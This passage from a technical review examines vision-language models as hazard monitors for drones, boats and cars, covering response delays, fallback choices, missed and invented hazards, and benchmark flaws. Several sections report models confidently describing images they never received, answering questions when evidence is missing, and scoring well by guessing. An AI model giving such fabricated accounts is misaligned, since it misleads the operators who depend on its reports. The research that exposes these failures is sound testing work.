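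The robot brakes at T_safe, whether or not the model has answered. A new plan based on the answer replaces the old one only after passing the same clearance check. The robot's safety while moving then depends on how well it predicts people's movements, not on the model's speed. For these predictions, Iqbal uses margins calibrated on simulated data.

In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while moving. Full reasoning cut wrong decisions about corridor signs from 25 to 1 per cent. But on a Jetson AGX Orin controlling a simulated robot live, it took an average of 26 to 92 seconds, depending on the task and the computer's other work. The search for T_safe covers only the next 10 seconds, so the robot presumably stood still for most of that time. Pedestrians programmed never to give way walked into the stationary robot in 32 per cent of the live missions.

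Stopping is a poor fallback in a corridor full of such people, and a worse one on a freeway. AESOP can offer better fallbacks, but someone has to define them beforehand.

Peng and colleagues let the robot keep moving and give late advice less weight. Their delivery robot has a fast planner that proposes many short paths several times a second, and a VLM picks one from a picture. By the time the choice arrives, the robot has moved on, so the planner favours whichever of its new paths most resembles the chosen one. The weight of the advice is

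w = exp(−age / τ),

where τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ at 4 seconds, advice that is 2 seconds old keeps 61 per cent of its weight, and advice that is 8 seconds old keeps 14.

On five real sidewalk routes, VLM answers took 1.5 to 3 seconds to arrive over a 4G phone connection, and a person had to take over 0.87 times per 100 metres. The rate was 3.49 with the fast planner alone and 8.15 when the robot followed each outdated choice until the next one arrived, so handling the delay badly was worse than not using the VLM.

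This suits advice about which side of a path to take, but not a verdict about danger. A landing site that was on fire eight seconds ago is probably still on fire, so the warning should not weaken with time. Systems that give advice and systems that judge danger also need different rules for when the VLM doesn't answer. Peng and colleagues' robot follows its own planner's first choice in that case. After an alarm, the same rule would let the vehicle continue without a verdict.

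### Cutting the reasoning short

A vehicle can also keep to a time limit by stopping the model when time runs out and using its reasoning so far. Sinha and colleagues suggested fixed word limits and decisions based on unfinished reasoning as future work.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted several open models at different points while they reasoned about mathematics and programming problems, and demanded an answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the time allowed. But a model stopped early on a hard problem often continued reasoning inside its answer, which could then be up to ten times as long as usual. Limiting the delay therefore requires a limit that covers both the reasoning and the answer.

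Asking a model to answer quickly was also risky. On the harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. Judging a road scene is a different task, so the effects there may be larger or smaller.

Iqbal tested different budgets of tokens (word fragments) on the robot task, with targets of at most 5 per cent wrong decisions and 10 per cent late arrivals. On a Jetson that was also processing camera images, immediate answers led to too many wrong decisions, and full reasoning led to too many late arrivals. For corridor signs, only a budget of 256 tokens met both targets. The right budget depends on the computer and its workload, so a designer has to find it by testing.

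A long wait is also a problem because the scene can change in the meantime. AESOP's slow reasoner assesses the scene as it was at the moment of the alarm, so if a second drone arrives two seconds later, the verdict will not account for it. Giving the model new information partway through its reasoning may not fix this. Wu and colleagues found that performance fell by up to 60 per cent when they changed a problem late in the reasoning, often because the model rejected the correction and continued with the original version.

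Training may help. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the video games Frogger and Snake, which kept running while the model reasoned. In Snake, when the game moved on every 200 tokens, showing the model each new position as it reasoned raised its reward from 0.56 to 0.94. When it moved on every 100 tokens, the same change raised the reward only from 0.54 to 0.57. The model reached 0.90 at that speed only after the researchers started its training with a slow game and gradually sped it up.

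*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the wait by doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. While the robot is operating normally, a VLM looks for possible places to stop or land and stores their positions, and a language model lists general kinds of danger, such as being close to people. After an alarm, the robot uses this information to plan a path without another slow query. The stored places may be out of date by then, so the robot must still check the route for danger with a fast embedding model.

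### Lost connections

AESOP's drone sent its queries to a remote server. This is often faster than running a model on board, even when the model is very small. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.76 seconds per query for a 256-million-parameter VLM on a Jetson and 0.72 seconds on a server, though the server figure excludes the time needed to send the picture. In the 4G recording used in the study, the connection speed fell to zero at one point.

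A robot running AESOP computes its recovery paths on board, so it still has them if it loses its connection to the model. With a default recovery region, it could land safely without the model's output, but it would also abandon its task for every harmless anomaly it met while disconnected.

Delays measured under normal conditions can also underestimate delays in an emergency, when many vehicles request help at once. Waymo's robotaxis had this problem in a similar arrangement, with people rather than language models as the helpers, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed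 answers added to the congestion. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A limit like AESOP's 4.3 seconds, which was based on 500 queries from one drone, would not have accounted for such a day. In a fleet, answers are likely to be late for many vehicles at once, and at the times when the vehicles most need them.

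### The same harmless object again

Waymo's cars could already handle most of the signals that held them up. A single keyboard could similarly delay a drone running AESOP. In the published algorithm, the fast detector resumes its checks as soon as the slow reasoner clears an anomaly, so a keyboard that is still in view can immediately trigger another alarm and slow the drone again.

False alarms can also make the drone wait. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check produces an average of one false alarm for about every 2 seconds of normal flight. If each caused a 3.1-second wait, the drone would spend about 60 per cent of its time waiting, though the share could be quite different if the false alarms came in clusters.

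Sinha and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn from the slow reasoner's verdicts, to avoid repeated queries about the same harmless thing. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) built a similar memory for dangers in *Don't Fool Me Twice*. When something pushes their drone off course, a VLM receives the camera images and a description of the drift, and names a likely cause, such as a fan. The system stores an embedding of the fan, and the next time one comes into view, the fast stage recognises it and the drone steers around it. Because the drone must encounter each kind of disturbance once before it can learn to avoid it, the method is tolerable for mild hazards such as a fan's gust, but not for a fire.

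AESOP's designers could easily give it a memory of harmless objects by adding each cleared scene to the cache of normal ones. But one wrong verdict would then suppress the alarm for every similar scene. In the air-taxi test, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought classified 18 per cent of the dangerous anomalies as harmless, and each of those would have entered the cache as normal. A safer version might add scenes only after the flight, once a person or a slower, better model had confirmed the verdict.

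## Can a model choose what the vehicle should do after an alarm?

When the slow reasoner judges an anomaly dangerous, the vehicle must either stop or go somewhere else. In AESOP, the model chooses from recovery regions that the designers listed in advance. Two systems from 2025 leave more of the decision to models. In Semantic Lookout, which Christensen and colleagues built to run after their embedding detector for boats, a VLM chooses among numbered paths on the camera image. In FORTRESS, where Ganai and colleagues moved the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm, models name safe places and kinds of danger, and a planner works out the route.

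| | AESOP | Semantic Lookout | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | One fallback from a fixed list | The number of a path, or 0 to stay put | Places to stop and dangers to avoid |
| When it answers | After the alarm | After the alarm | Before the alarm |
| What limits the route | A planner keeps the listed regions within reach | A filter removes paths that leave the water or pass close to its edge | A planner avoids places that resemble a named danger |

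A fixed list is the easiest to check because engineers can inspect every landing site in advance, and the model cannot send the drone anywhere else. But someone has to prepare the list for each area, and the model still has to choose well from it. Pazhetam (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems using Introspective LLMs*, tested an LLM on three tasks: classifying a scene as safe or hazardous, choosing a fallback, and predicting a set of feasible fallbacks. Introspective planning, which grounds the model's reasoning in prior knowledge, improved both accuracy and the choice of safe fallbacks. A set of fallbacks would suit a planner like AESOP's, which could discard any that the vehicle cannot reach in time.

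### Numbered paths across a harbour

Christensen and colleagues tested Semantic Lookout on a five-metre electric research boat in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. After an alarm, a neural network labels each pixel in one frame from the forward camera as water or not water, producing a water mask. A program then generates many short, straight paths from the bow and projects them onto the image.

Let W(u) be 1 if pixel u shows water and 0 if it does not, and let D(u) be the distance in pixels from u to the nearest pixel that is not water. The program keeps a path only if every visible point on it satisfies

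W(u) = 1 and D(u) ≥ 40.

The 40-pixel safety margin covers less distance near the boat than far away, so it is thinnest where the boat would hit something soonest. The researchers suggest adding radar or a laser scanner in a finished product. From the remaining paths, the program selects up to 15 that are well spread out and draws them on the image with numbers. Option 0 is to hold station, using the thrusters to stay in place.

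The VLM receives this image with instructions to prefer 0 when uncertain. Its answer must follow a fixed format, with at most 15 words each on what the image shows, why that matters and what the boat should do, followed by the number of a path and the VLM's confidence. The boat acts only on the number. If the answer is invalid or never arrives, or if no path passed the water test, the boat holds station and notifies the operator.

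The paths are fixed to positions in the harbour at the moment of the alarm, so path 11 leads to the same place even if the boat drifts before the answer arrives. The boat follows its path at 1 knot, about half a metre per second. It does not choose again until an operator takes over or the alarm clears.

An operator on shore can take over at any time with a joystick. The command to the thrusters is

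(1 − α) × autopilot + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick,

where α rises from 0 to 1 after the operator moves the stick. The joystick therefore has an immediate effect, but at first only at half strength, while the autopilot keeps its full strength. If the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the operator prevails once α passes one third.

### Rules for ships without crews

Semantic Lookout's design follows a draft code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The draft required a system to detect when it was outside the conditions it was designed for. A ship that left its safe operating limits had to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who had to be able to take control immediately. The system could not change the voyage plan without approval, so Semantic Lookout makes one short manoeuvre and leaves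 the planned route unchanged.

The manoeuvre is meant to protect the boat until a person takes over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which takeovers could last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

IMO adopted the code in May 2026. It is voluntary for cargo ships from 1 July 2026, and a binding version should enter into force in 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The adopted text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, keeps the draft's main requirements. Under it, designers should also define the response in a fallback state beforehand and be able to test it. That could be difficult for a system like Semantic Lookout because, although its rules for drawing paths are fixed, the paths themselves and the VLM's choice depend on the image.

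### Forty scenes and a panel of people

The researchers prepared ten scenes for each of four hazards: a flag that warns of divers, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but an image model added the fires and signs to photographs from the boat. Ten VLMs from 2024 and 2025, some at several reasoning settings, judged every scene three times.

GPT-5 then marked each written answer against a short reference text by people. The score for scene understanding was

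0.5 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action.

The parts, each scored from 0 to 1, measure whether the VLM identified the hazard, explained why it mattered and proposed a sensible action in words.

For the choice of path, at least 11 people viewed each scene, marked every option they found acceptable and picked the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them accepted it. Up to three options could count as best when opinion was split. The VLM answered three times, and its choice was the number it gave at least twice, or 0 if all three answers differed.

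The researchers compared the VLMs with simple rules that use only the geometry of the paths.

| Model or rule | Average delay | Scene understanding | Acceptable choice | Choice among the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 17 s | 0.85 | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7 s | 0.83 | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30 s | 0.87 | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59 s | 0.87 | 55% | 43% |
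| GPT-4o | 8 s | 0.75 | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 s | 0.73 | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 s | 0.77 | 48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 s | 0.51 | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 s | 0.83 | 45% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 s | 0.55 | 40% | 23% |
| Path furthest to starboard (right) | none | none | 50% | 13% |
| Always hold station | none | none | 45% | 38% |
| Path with the most clearance | none | none | 30% | 5% |
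| Path that leads furthest forward | none | none | 25% | 10% |
| Path closest to the current heading | none | none | 13% | 0% |

GPT-5 needed little reasoning to describe the scenes well, scoring 0.83 after 7 seconds and 0.87 after 59 seconds. It was also the judge and may have given higher scores to answers phrased like its own, but it also led in the comparison with people, which involved no AI judge. Diver flags were the hardest, with a top score of 0.62. Nearly every model described the fires well.

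The advantage in choosing paths is less certain. GPT-5 with low reasoning made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes and the best choice in 19. A boat that always holds station did so in 18 and 15. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on both measures. GPT-5 with low reasoning was also the best of 21 set-ups tested on these scenes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

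Always choosing the path furthest to starboard did better than GPT-5 with low reasoning on two of the hazards. That path was acceptable in seven of the ten diver scenes and seven of the ten scenes with a person in the water, while GPT-5 chose an acceptable path in six and five. However, the starboard path was among the best in only one of those 20 scenes.

### Moving away from a fire

Christensen and colleagues simulated the chosen paths in the ten fire scenes and measured how much the distance to the fire changed. They used these scenes because a boat should clearly not approach a fire, whereas people may disagree about the best way past a diver's flag.

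| Choice | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Hold station | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Furthest to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Closest to the current heading | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |

The boat ended up further from the fire on average, but more than half of the total gain came from one scene, at 19.5 metres. Without that scene, the average gain is about 1.7 metres. In the first ten seconds the boat moved slightly closer, presumably because the fires were in front of the camera and every path the system can choose leads forward.

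The researchers also ran the system five times on the real boat, with a diver's flag on a buoy. A person triggered the alarm by hand, and GPT-5 with medium reasoning took about 30 seconds to choose a path, using a single answer instead of a vote. In the run the paper describes in detail, it recognised the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy. All five operators, three of whom had no boating experience, then took over and steered safely to the dock. Several had been unsure whether the boat was already acting or only suggesting an action.

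The method assumes that the boat starts from rest, so it has no plan for the time the VLM takes to respond. At its normal 2 knots, the boat would travel 31 metres in 30 seconds. A combined system could use AESOP's recovery paths, which cover this period.

### Naming safe places in advance

Engineers write general strategies for FORTRESS, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A VLM called Molmo then points to suitable places in the camera image, and a depth camera converts these points into positions. Another model lists the dangers in short phrases such as "turbulence" or "high temperature".

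To find out which places are dangerous, Ganai and colleagues compare descriptions with these dangers in an embedding model. If e is the embedding of the objects near a place and e_φ is the embedding of danger φ, the distance between them is

d(e, φ) = 1 − cos(e, e_φ).

For each danger φ, the method sets a threshold Δ_φ so that at least a fraction 1 − α of the descriptions from safe operation are at a distance of Δ_φ or more from that danger. The robot treats a place as unsafe if d(e, φ) < Δ_φ for any danger on the list. Ten dangers could therefore wrongly exclude up to ten times as many safe places as one.

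Unlike AESOP's detector, which flags anything unfamiliar, this test flags anything unusually close in meaning to a known kind of danger. In a room under construction, a four-legged robot treated a person and a ladder as safe when they appeared separately. A person standing on a ladder triggered a "worker injury" alarm, even though the robot's earlier data contained no such accident.

After an alarm, the planner grows a tree of possible paths, discards those that enter unsafe places and looks for one that reaches a stored goal. If it finds none, it tries another goal or strategy. On a small onboard computer, checking for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. The queries that run before the alarm took almost 6 seconds to find places and 4 to 16 seconds to list dangers.

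The researchers tested the danger check on written scenes for boats and cars and on data from the four-legged robot. The table gives balanced accuracy for three embedding models and for three OpenAI models that judged each scene directly.

| Method | Boat | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
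| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 76% | 61% | 64% |

The method proposed by Ganai and colleagues is about as accurate as asking a reasoning model. Averaged over the three tests, Voyage AI's embeddings reach 86 per cent and o3-mini 84. Ganai and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate, which is true of the best embedding model for each test, but that model differs from test to test, and a designer would have to choose one before knowing the results. The clear benefit is speed, since o3-mini needed 3.2 seconds per answer.

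In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof in more than 90 per cent of cases. A version of AESOP with the same landing places, but without the danger check, planned routes to a rooftop party and close to a fire engine. A third planner kept 4 metres away from every detected object, dangerous or not, and often found no route. In a demonstration with a real drone and model buildings, FORTRESS avoided a burning roof, a construction site and a rooftop car park, and landed on a roof garden.

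*System-1/2 Safe Autonomy* (2026), a Princeton thesis, argues for a similar division of labour, in which models should add dangers to the robot's map and a conventional planner should decide how to move. Its planner worked in simulation, but the complete system was far from reliable on a real four-legged robot. The model's answers came late, the system put hazards in the wrong place on its map, and the robot lost track of its own position.

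### When every option is bad

If all the regions on AESOP's list have become dangerous, its model can at best pick the least dangerous one. Semantic Lookout's filter removes paths that touch land or visible obstacles, but it keeps paths that cross the water above a diver. Only the VLM can reject such a path, and its only alternative is to hold station.

The harbour test could not show how often people would have rejected every option in a scene, because the researchers counted those rejections as votes for holding station. This may have made holding station look more acceptable than it was.

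FORTRESS can report that it has found no safe route, and it records which danger ruled out each goal. An operator could use that record, but a drone with a low battery still has to land somewhere. The drone could rank the remaining places by their distance from the named dangers, but these distances measure similarity in meaning, so a roof that scores slightly worse than another may be far more dangerous.

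### When the reason and the choice disagree

GPT-4.1 was among the best at describing the harbour scenes, but its choices scored the same as always holding station on both measures for all four hazards. It probably chose option 0, holding station, nearly every time. In the scenes with the diver's flag, the actions it proposed in words scored 0.71 out of 1, but the option it chose was acceptable in only one of ten scenes.

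Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because only the written answers could earn partial credit. The tasks also differ in difficulty. "Keep well clear of the buoy" is good advice in almost any scene with a diver, but to follow it, the model has to work out which of 15 lines on a picture stays clear of the buoy. Christensen and colleagues consider this step a key remaining bottleneck.

Conversely, some models proposed slowing down or keeping clear without having recognised the hazard. Their advice sounded sensible but was too general to show that they had understood the scene.

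A mismatch matters more when an operator reads the explanation while the boat acts on the number. If the text describes a detour to the left and the boat turns right, the operator may lose seconds working out which is correct. A program could catch the most obvious cases by comparing the direction in the text with the direction of the path, and make the boat hold its position if they differ.

### When stopping is dangerous

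Semantic Lookout holds station after almost every fault, including a lost connection, an invalid answer or a split vote. But people found holding station acceptable in only one of the ten diver scenes, compared with seven of the ten scenes with signs. The default is therefore least suitable for divers, the hazard that the models recognise worst. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a vessel is not always possible and can increase the danger.

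The adopted maritime code allows for this. According to the IMO, being in a fallback state "should not result in an intolerable risk", and some ships may need more than one independent fallback. For example, a boat could hold its position near a keep-out sign but go back the way it came when there is smoke ahead. It would then need a way to choose between the two that still works when the VLM does not respond.

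Cars have fewer good places to stop. FORTRESS could direct a car to an empty road shoulder if one is within reach. On a freeway without a shoulder, the safest response may be to keep moving and merge into another lane, but Ganai and colleagues leave such moving goals to future work. AESOP's guarantee does not cover such goals either, because it requires each recovery region to be a place where the vehicle can stay indefinitely.

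## Which hazards do the models miss, and which do they invent?

A fallback can't help with a hazard the model fails to report, and an invented hazard can make a vehicle stop or turn unnecessarily. Vision-language models also make errors about things they have perceived correctly, so a tester has to distinguish four cases.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed object | The description leaves out a pedestrian ahead |
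| Invented object | The model reports a car on an empty stretch of road |
| Misjudged object or event | The model describes a collision as a near miss |
| Wrong reason | The model correctly reports danger but blames a car that isn't there |

When a description leaves out a truck that is merging dangerously, it can be hard to tell whether the model failed to detect the truck or detected it but treated it as unimportant. Zhou distinguished these two failures in construction scenes by examining the models' internal activity, but most benchmarks score only the answer.

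Models seem to miss objects more often than they invent them, at least when they have to list everything in view. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026), GPT-4o overlooked 2,123 objects and invented 154. GPT-4.5-preview, from early 2025, overlooked fewer objects (1,591) but invented more (252). Many of the overlooked objects may have been harmless, so these counts don't show how often the models miss hazards.

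### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips. Every clip in the benchmark, DashBench, shows a rare or dangerous event, such as a collision or a car going out of control. The models received 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, answered whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening, and explained why. Another language model accepted an explanation only if the cause, the road users responsible and the timing all matched a reference description.

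| Model | Clips flagged | Clips explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 40% |
| MiniCPM4.5 (8B) | 88% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 78% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 72% | 26% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video (7B) | 67% | 2% |

In about half of the clips, GPT-5 flagged a hazard but explained it wrongly or incompletely. The middle column is a weak measure of detection, because a program that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. DashBench has no ordinary clips, so it cannot measure false alarms. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026), a collection of more than 600 dashcam clips, includes drives without an incident.

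Manalu and colleagues found that the models most often left out the event or invented road users. In collision clips, they also invented actions and described real impacts as near misses. The researchers illustrate these errors with examples, so it is unclear how common each one was.

Seven models trained specifically on driving data did worse than the general ones. The best of the seven averaged 10 per cent correct across the test's prompts, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5. All seven were small, which may explain part of the difference. The seven did not include *HazardVLM* (Xiao, Dianati and colleagues, 2025), which describes road hazards from video in real time.

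The GPT-5 version in DashBench dates from August 2025. No published road test seems to have measured how often the leading models of late 2026 miss or invent hazards.

A wrong explanation does little harm if an alarm only makes the vehicle slow down. But if the model also plans the path, steering away from an imaginary car could bring the vehicle closer to a real one.

Models also give wrong reasons in robot laboratories. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, collected 1,001 images of a robot preparing silicone, half showing something wrong, such as a missing container. For one image, a model answered "anomaly" to three increasingly detailed prompts but gave a different reason each time: a cap possibly from another batch, a cap that should have been off, and liquid in a tube that should have been empty. The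 model also flagged a normal image because an orange cap supposedly showed that the tube was not empty.

The paper's error rates understate how often the models miss anomalies and raise false alarms. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4o has a reported missed-detection rate of 3 per cent and a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. But in every row of the results, these two rates, the accuracy and the share of uncertain answers add up to 100 per cent, so they must be shares of all images, not of the anomalous or normal ones. If half of the test images were anomalous, GPT-4o missed about 6 per cent of the anomalies and raised false alarms on about 34 per cent of the normal images. On the same assumption, Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed the same share of anomalies but raised false alarms on about 71 per cent of the normal images. All the figures also fit counts out of 101, so Lin and colleagues probably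 tested a sample and not the whole collection.

### Objects seen but misjudged

Models are usually better at naming what is in a road scene than at interpreting it. In *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026), models typically answered 70 to 95 per cent of questions about weather, roads and objects correctly, but often fewer than half of those about accidents and traffic violations. In *VRU-Accident*, Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty (2025) found that models also did reasonably well on the visible details of accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, but poorly on causes, accident types and whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

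*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduced an earlier benchmark, CODA-LM, which has separate tasks for describing the whole scene, describing one region and giving driving advice. This separation makes it easier to see where an answer goes wrong. A model that fails only at driving advice has identified the hazard but drawn the wrong conclusion. CODA-LM uses still images, so it cannot test whether a model understands movement.

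*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 road images from Bangladesh, with hazards such as weaving motorcycles, flooded roads and buses that block the view. For 88 to 89 per cent of the images, the models correctly identified whether a hazard was present. But 89 per cent of the images contained a hazard, so always answering "hazard" would have done equally well.

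The other answers were much worse. No model chose the right type of hazard from 12 categories in more than 38 per cent of the images. InternVL3-8B, which had the best overall score for severity, recognised none of the 58 most severe cases. When asked whether a danger was immediate or might develop later, the models were right in only 2 to 12 per cent of the images, while always answering "later" would have scored 81 per cent. Some of these disagreements with the labels may be reasonable, because a single annotator labelled each image before two reviewers checked it, and a still picture gives limited information about timing.

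### How a hazard disappears

A VLM usually shrinks a camera image, which removes detail, then divides it into squares and turns each square into an embedding. In the Bangladesh test, Al Maruf and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-VL to about 401,000 pixels per image. The model uses one embedding for every 28 by 28 pixel square, so it had at most 512 embeddings for a whole scene.

The height of an object in the original image, in pixels, is

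h = f × H / d,

where H is its real height, d its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 34 pixels high. Shrinking a full HD image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to the limit reduces every length to 44 per cent, which leaves 15 pixels. The pedestrian is now about half as tall as one square, and the same embedding also has to represent the road or wall behind. A car travelling at 40 mph would cover the 50 metres in less than 3 seconds.

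*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* measured how image corruption affects a hazard score based on CLIP embeddings. Some kinds of corruption made the score unstable even though they changed the embedding only moderately.

Hazards can also fall between frames. DashBench clips last 7.7 seconds on average, so 16 frames are about 0.48 seconds apart, in which time a car at 40 mph travels almost 9 metres. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) describes a system that takes every twelfth frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, or one every 0.4 seconds. If an event lasts t seconds and the frames are Δ seconds apart, with t shorter than Δ, the probability that no frame shows it is

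1 − t/Δ.

For example, a child visible for 0.2 seconds between two parked cars has a 58 per cent chance of appearing in none of the frames at DashBench's spacing. Even if one frame shows the child, the model may need another to determine which way the child is moving.

Frame sampling was probably not the main problem in DashBench, because Manalu and colleagues kept only clips in which the event was recognisable from the 16 frames. They also ran a second test on 823 clips in which the event took up less than half of the clip's length, drawing all 16 frames from the event. GPT-5's share of correct explanations rose only from 47 to 51 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38 to 45.

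The third mechanism is expectation. A VLM learns from text and images which answers are common, and it can fall back on these when the image provides little information. A simplified way to describe this is

odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the image evidence.

If nine cars in ten drive straight ahead, the odds of "straight ahead" against "turning" are 9 to 1 before the model receives any image. To change the answer, the image has to favour "turning" by more than 9 to 1. A clear view of the car's front wheels might do that, but a blurred shape in the distance probably won't. Training rewards answers that roughly follow this pattern, although the model doesn't calculate these odds explicitly.

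A model's expectations can also lead it to add false details to a real object. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested models that drive a car and explain their decisions in words. When a stopped car was outside the vehicle's path, two Alpamayo models invented something in 12 to 40 per cent of cases at medium and close range. Mostly they described the real car as doing something it wasn't, such as overtaking in the left lane. When the stopped car blocked the road, they invented almost nothing. Distance alone does not explain this difference. *VLADriveBench* suggests that a single dominant obstacle leaves less doubt about what to do.

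### Good scores without a usable image

A model that relies on expectations can do well in a test if the expected answer is usually correct. Xie, Kong and colleagues showed this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) with DriveBench, a benchmark in which they replaced some road images with degraded or completely black ones. The table gives the accuracy of four models from 2023 and 2024 on questions with three possible answers, mostly about how another road user was moving. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

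| Model | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93 per cent with the images. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B look equally good in the middle column, but only Qwen's score depended on the image. The questions made guessing easier because they included the camera and the object's position in the image. A car in a certain part of the front view, for example, is probably going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going straight ahead" for every kind of image corruption.

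The same tendency can make a model look robust. When Xie and colleagues added fog, darkness or camera faults, people's accuracy fell considerably, but most models' scores hardly changed. When the researchers mentioned the problem in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 4 to 14 percentage points for 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption. Models also replied more often that they could not tell, so the lower score may be an improvement for a safety monitor.

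Accident benchmarks have this weakness too. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, asked four open VLMs multiple-choice questions with and without the video. They define two measures:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy of random guessing

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without video | With video | Visual Gain |
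|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20% | 53% | 49% | −5 points |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 47% | 63% | +16 points |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 31% | 43% | +12 points |
| AccidentBench | 25% | 30% | 33% | +3 points |

On VRU-Accident, the models scored 38 points above chance, but they could gain 22 of those points without the video. On MM-AU, adding the video lowered their scores. One answer phrase was correct 234 times in MM-AU, so a model could learn to pick it by its wording. DashBench takes most of its clips from MM-AU, but its questions are open-ended, so models have no answer options to pick from.

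Korkut and colleagues reduced the problem by removing questions that models answered confidently from the text alone, unless the video made the right answer more probable. This left 836 of MM-AU's 2,453 questions and raised the Visual Gain of a model not used in the selection from about zero to 7 points.

Newer general-purpose models also answer questions about images they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from questions in 20 subject areas. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. On six established benchmarks, mainly medical and academic, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy without images. None of these tests involved driving, but a robot's camera image can also fail to upload. Readers cannot recognise such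 an answer from its text alone, so testers have to repeat the question without the image and compare the two responses, as in *Mirage Probes* (2026).

On the road, a model is more likely to be missing part of the evidence than the whole image. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses two versions of each question, one with enough camera views to answer it and one without. The second version lacks something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car was moving, so the model should decline to answer. Five open models answered between 30 and 71 per cent of the questions they should have declined.

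### What the remedies achieve

Brusnicki and colleagues found that larger images improved anomaly detection only slightly, though higher resolution should help with distant objects. Manalu and colleagues tried SECOND, which examines objects at several scales and adjusts the model's choice of words accordingly. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's average score on DashBench from 8.6 to 9.0 per cent. Of two other methods for reducing invented details, one raised the score to 9.8 per cent and the other lowered it to 7.2 per cent. These methods change how a model chooses its words, so they may not recover details already lost in image encoding.

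When the model marks the hazard in the image, people can check the mark, but a correct mark does not guarantee a justified answer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B marked all the relevant objects for 52 per cent of the questions about motion. It handled both versions of the question correctly in only 1 per cent, because it also answered when it could not know whether the car was moving.

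Training had a much larger effect. The researchers first trained Google's Gemma-4-12B to decline when evidence was missing, then trained a second copy to also mark the evidence.

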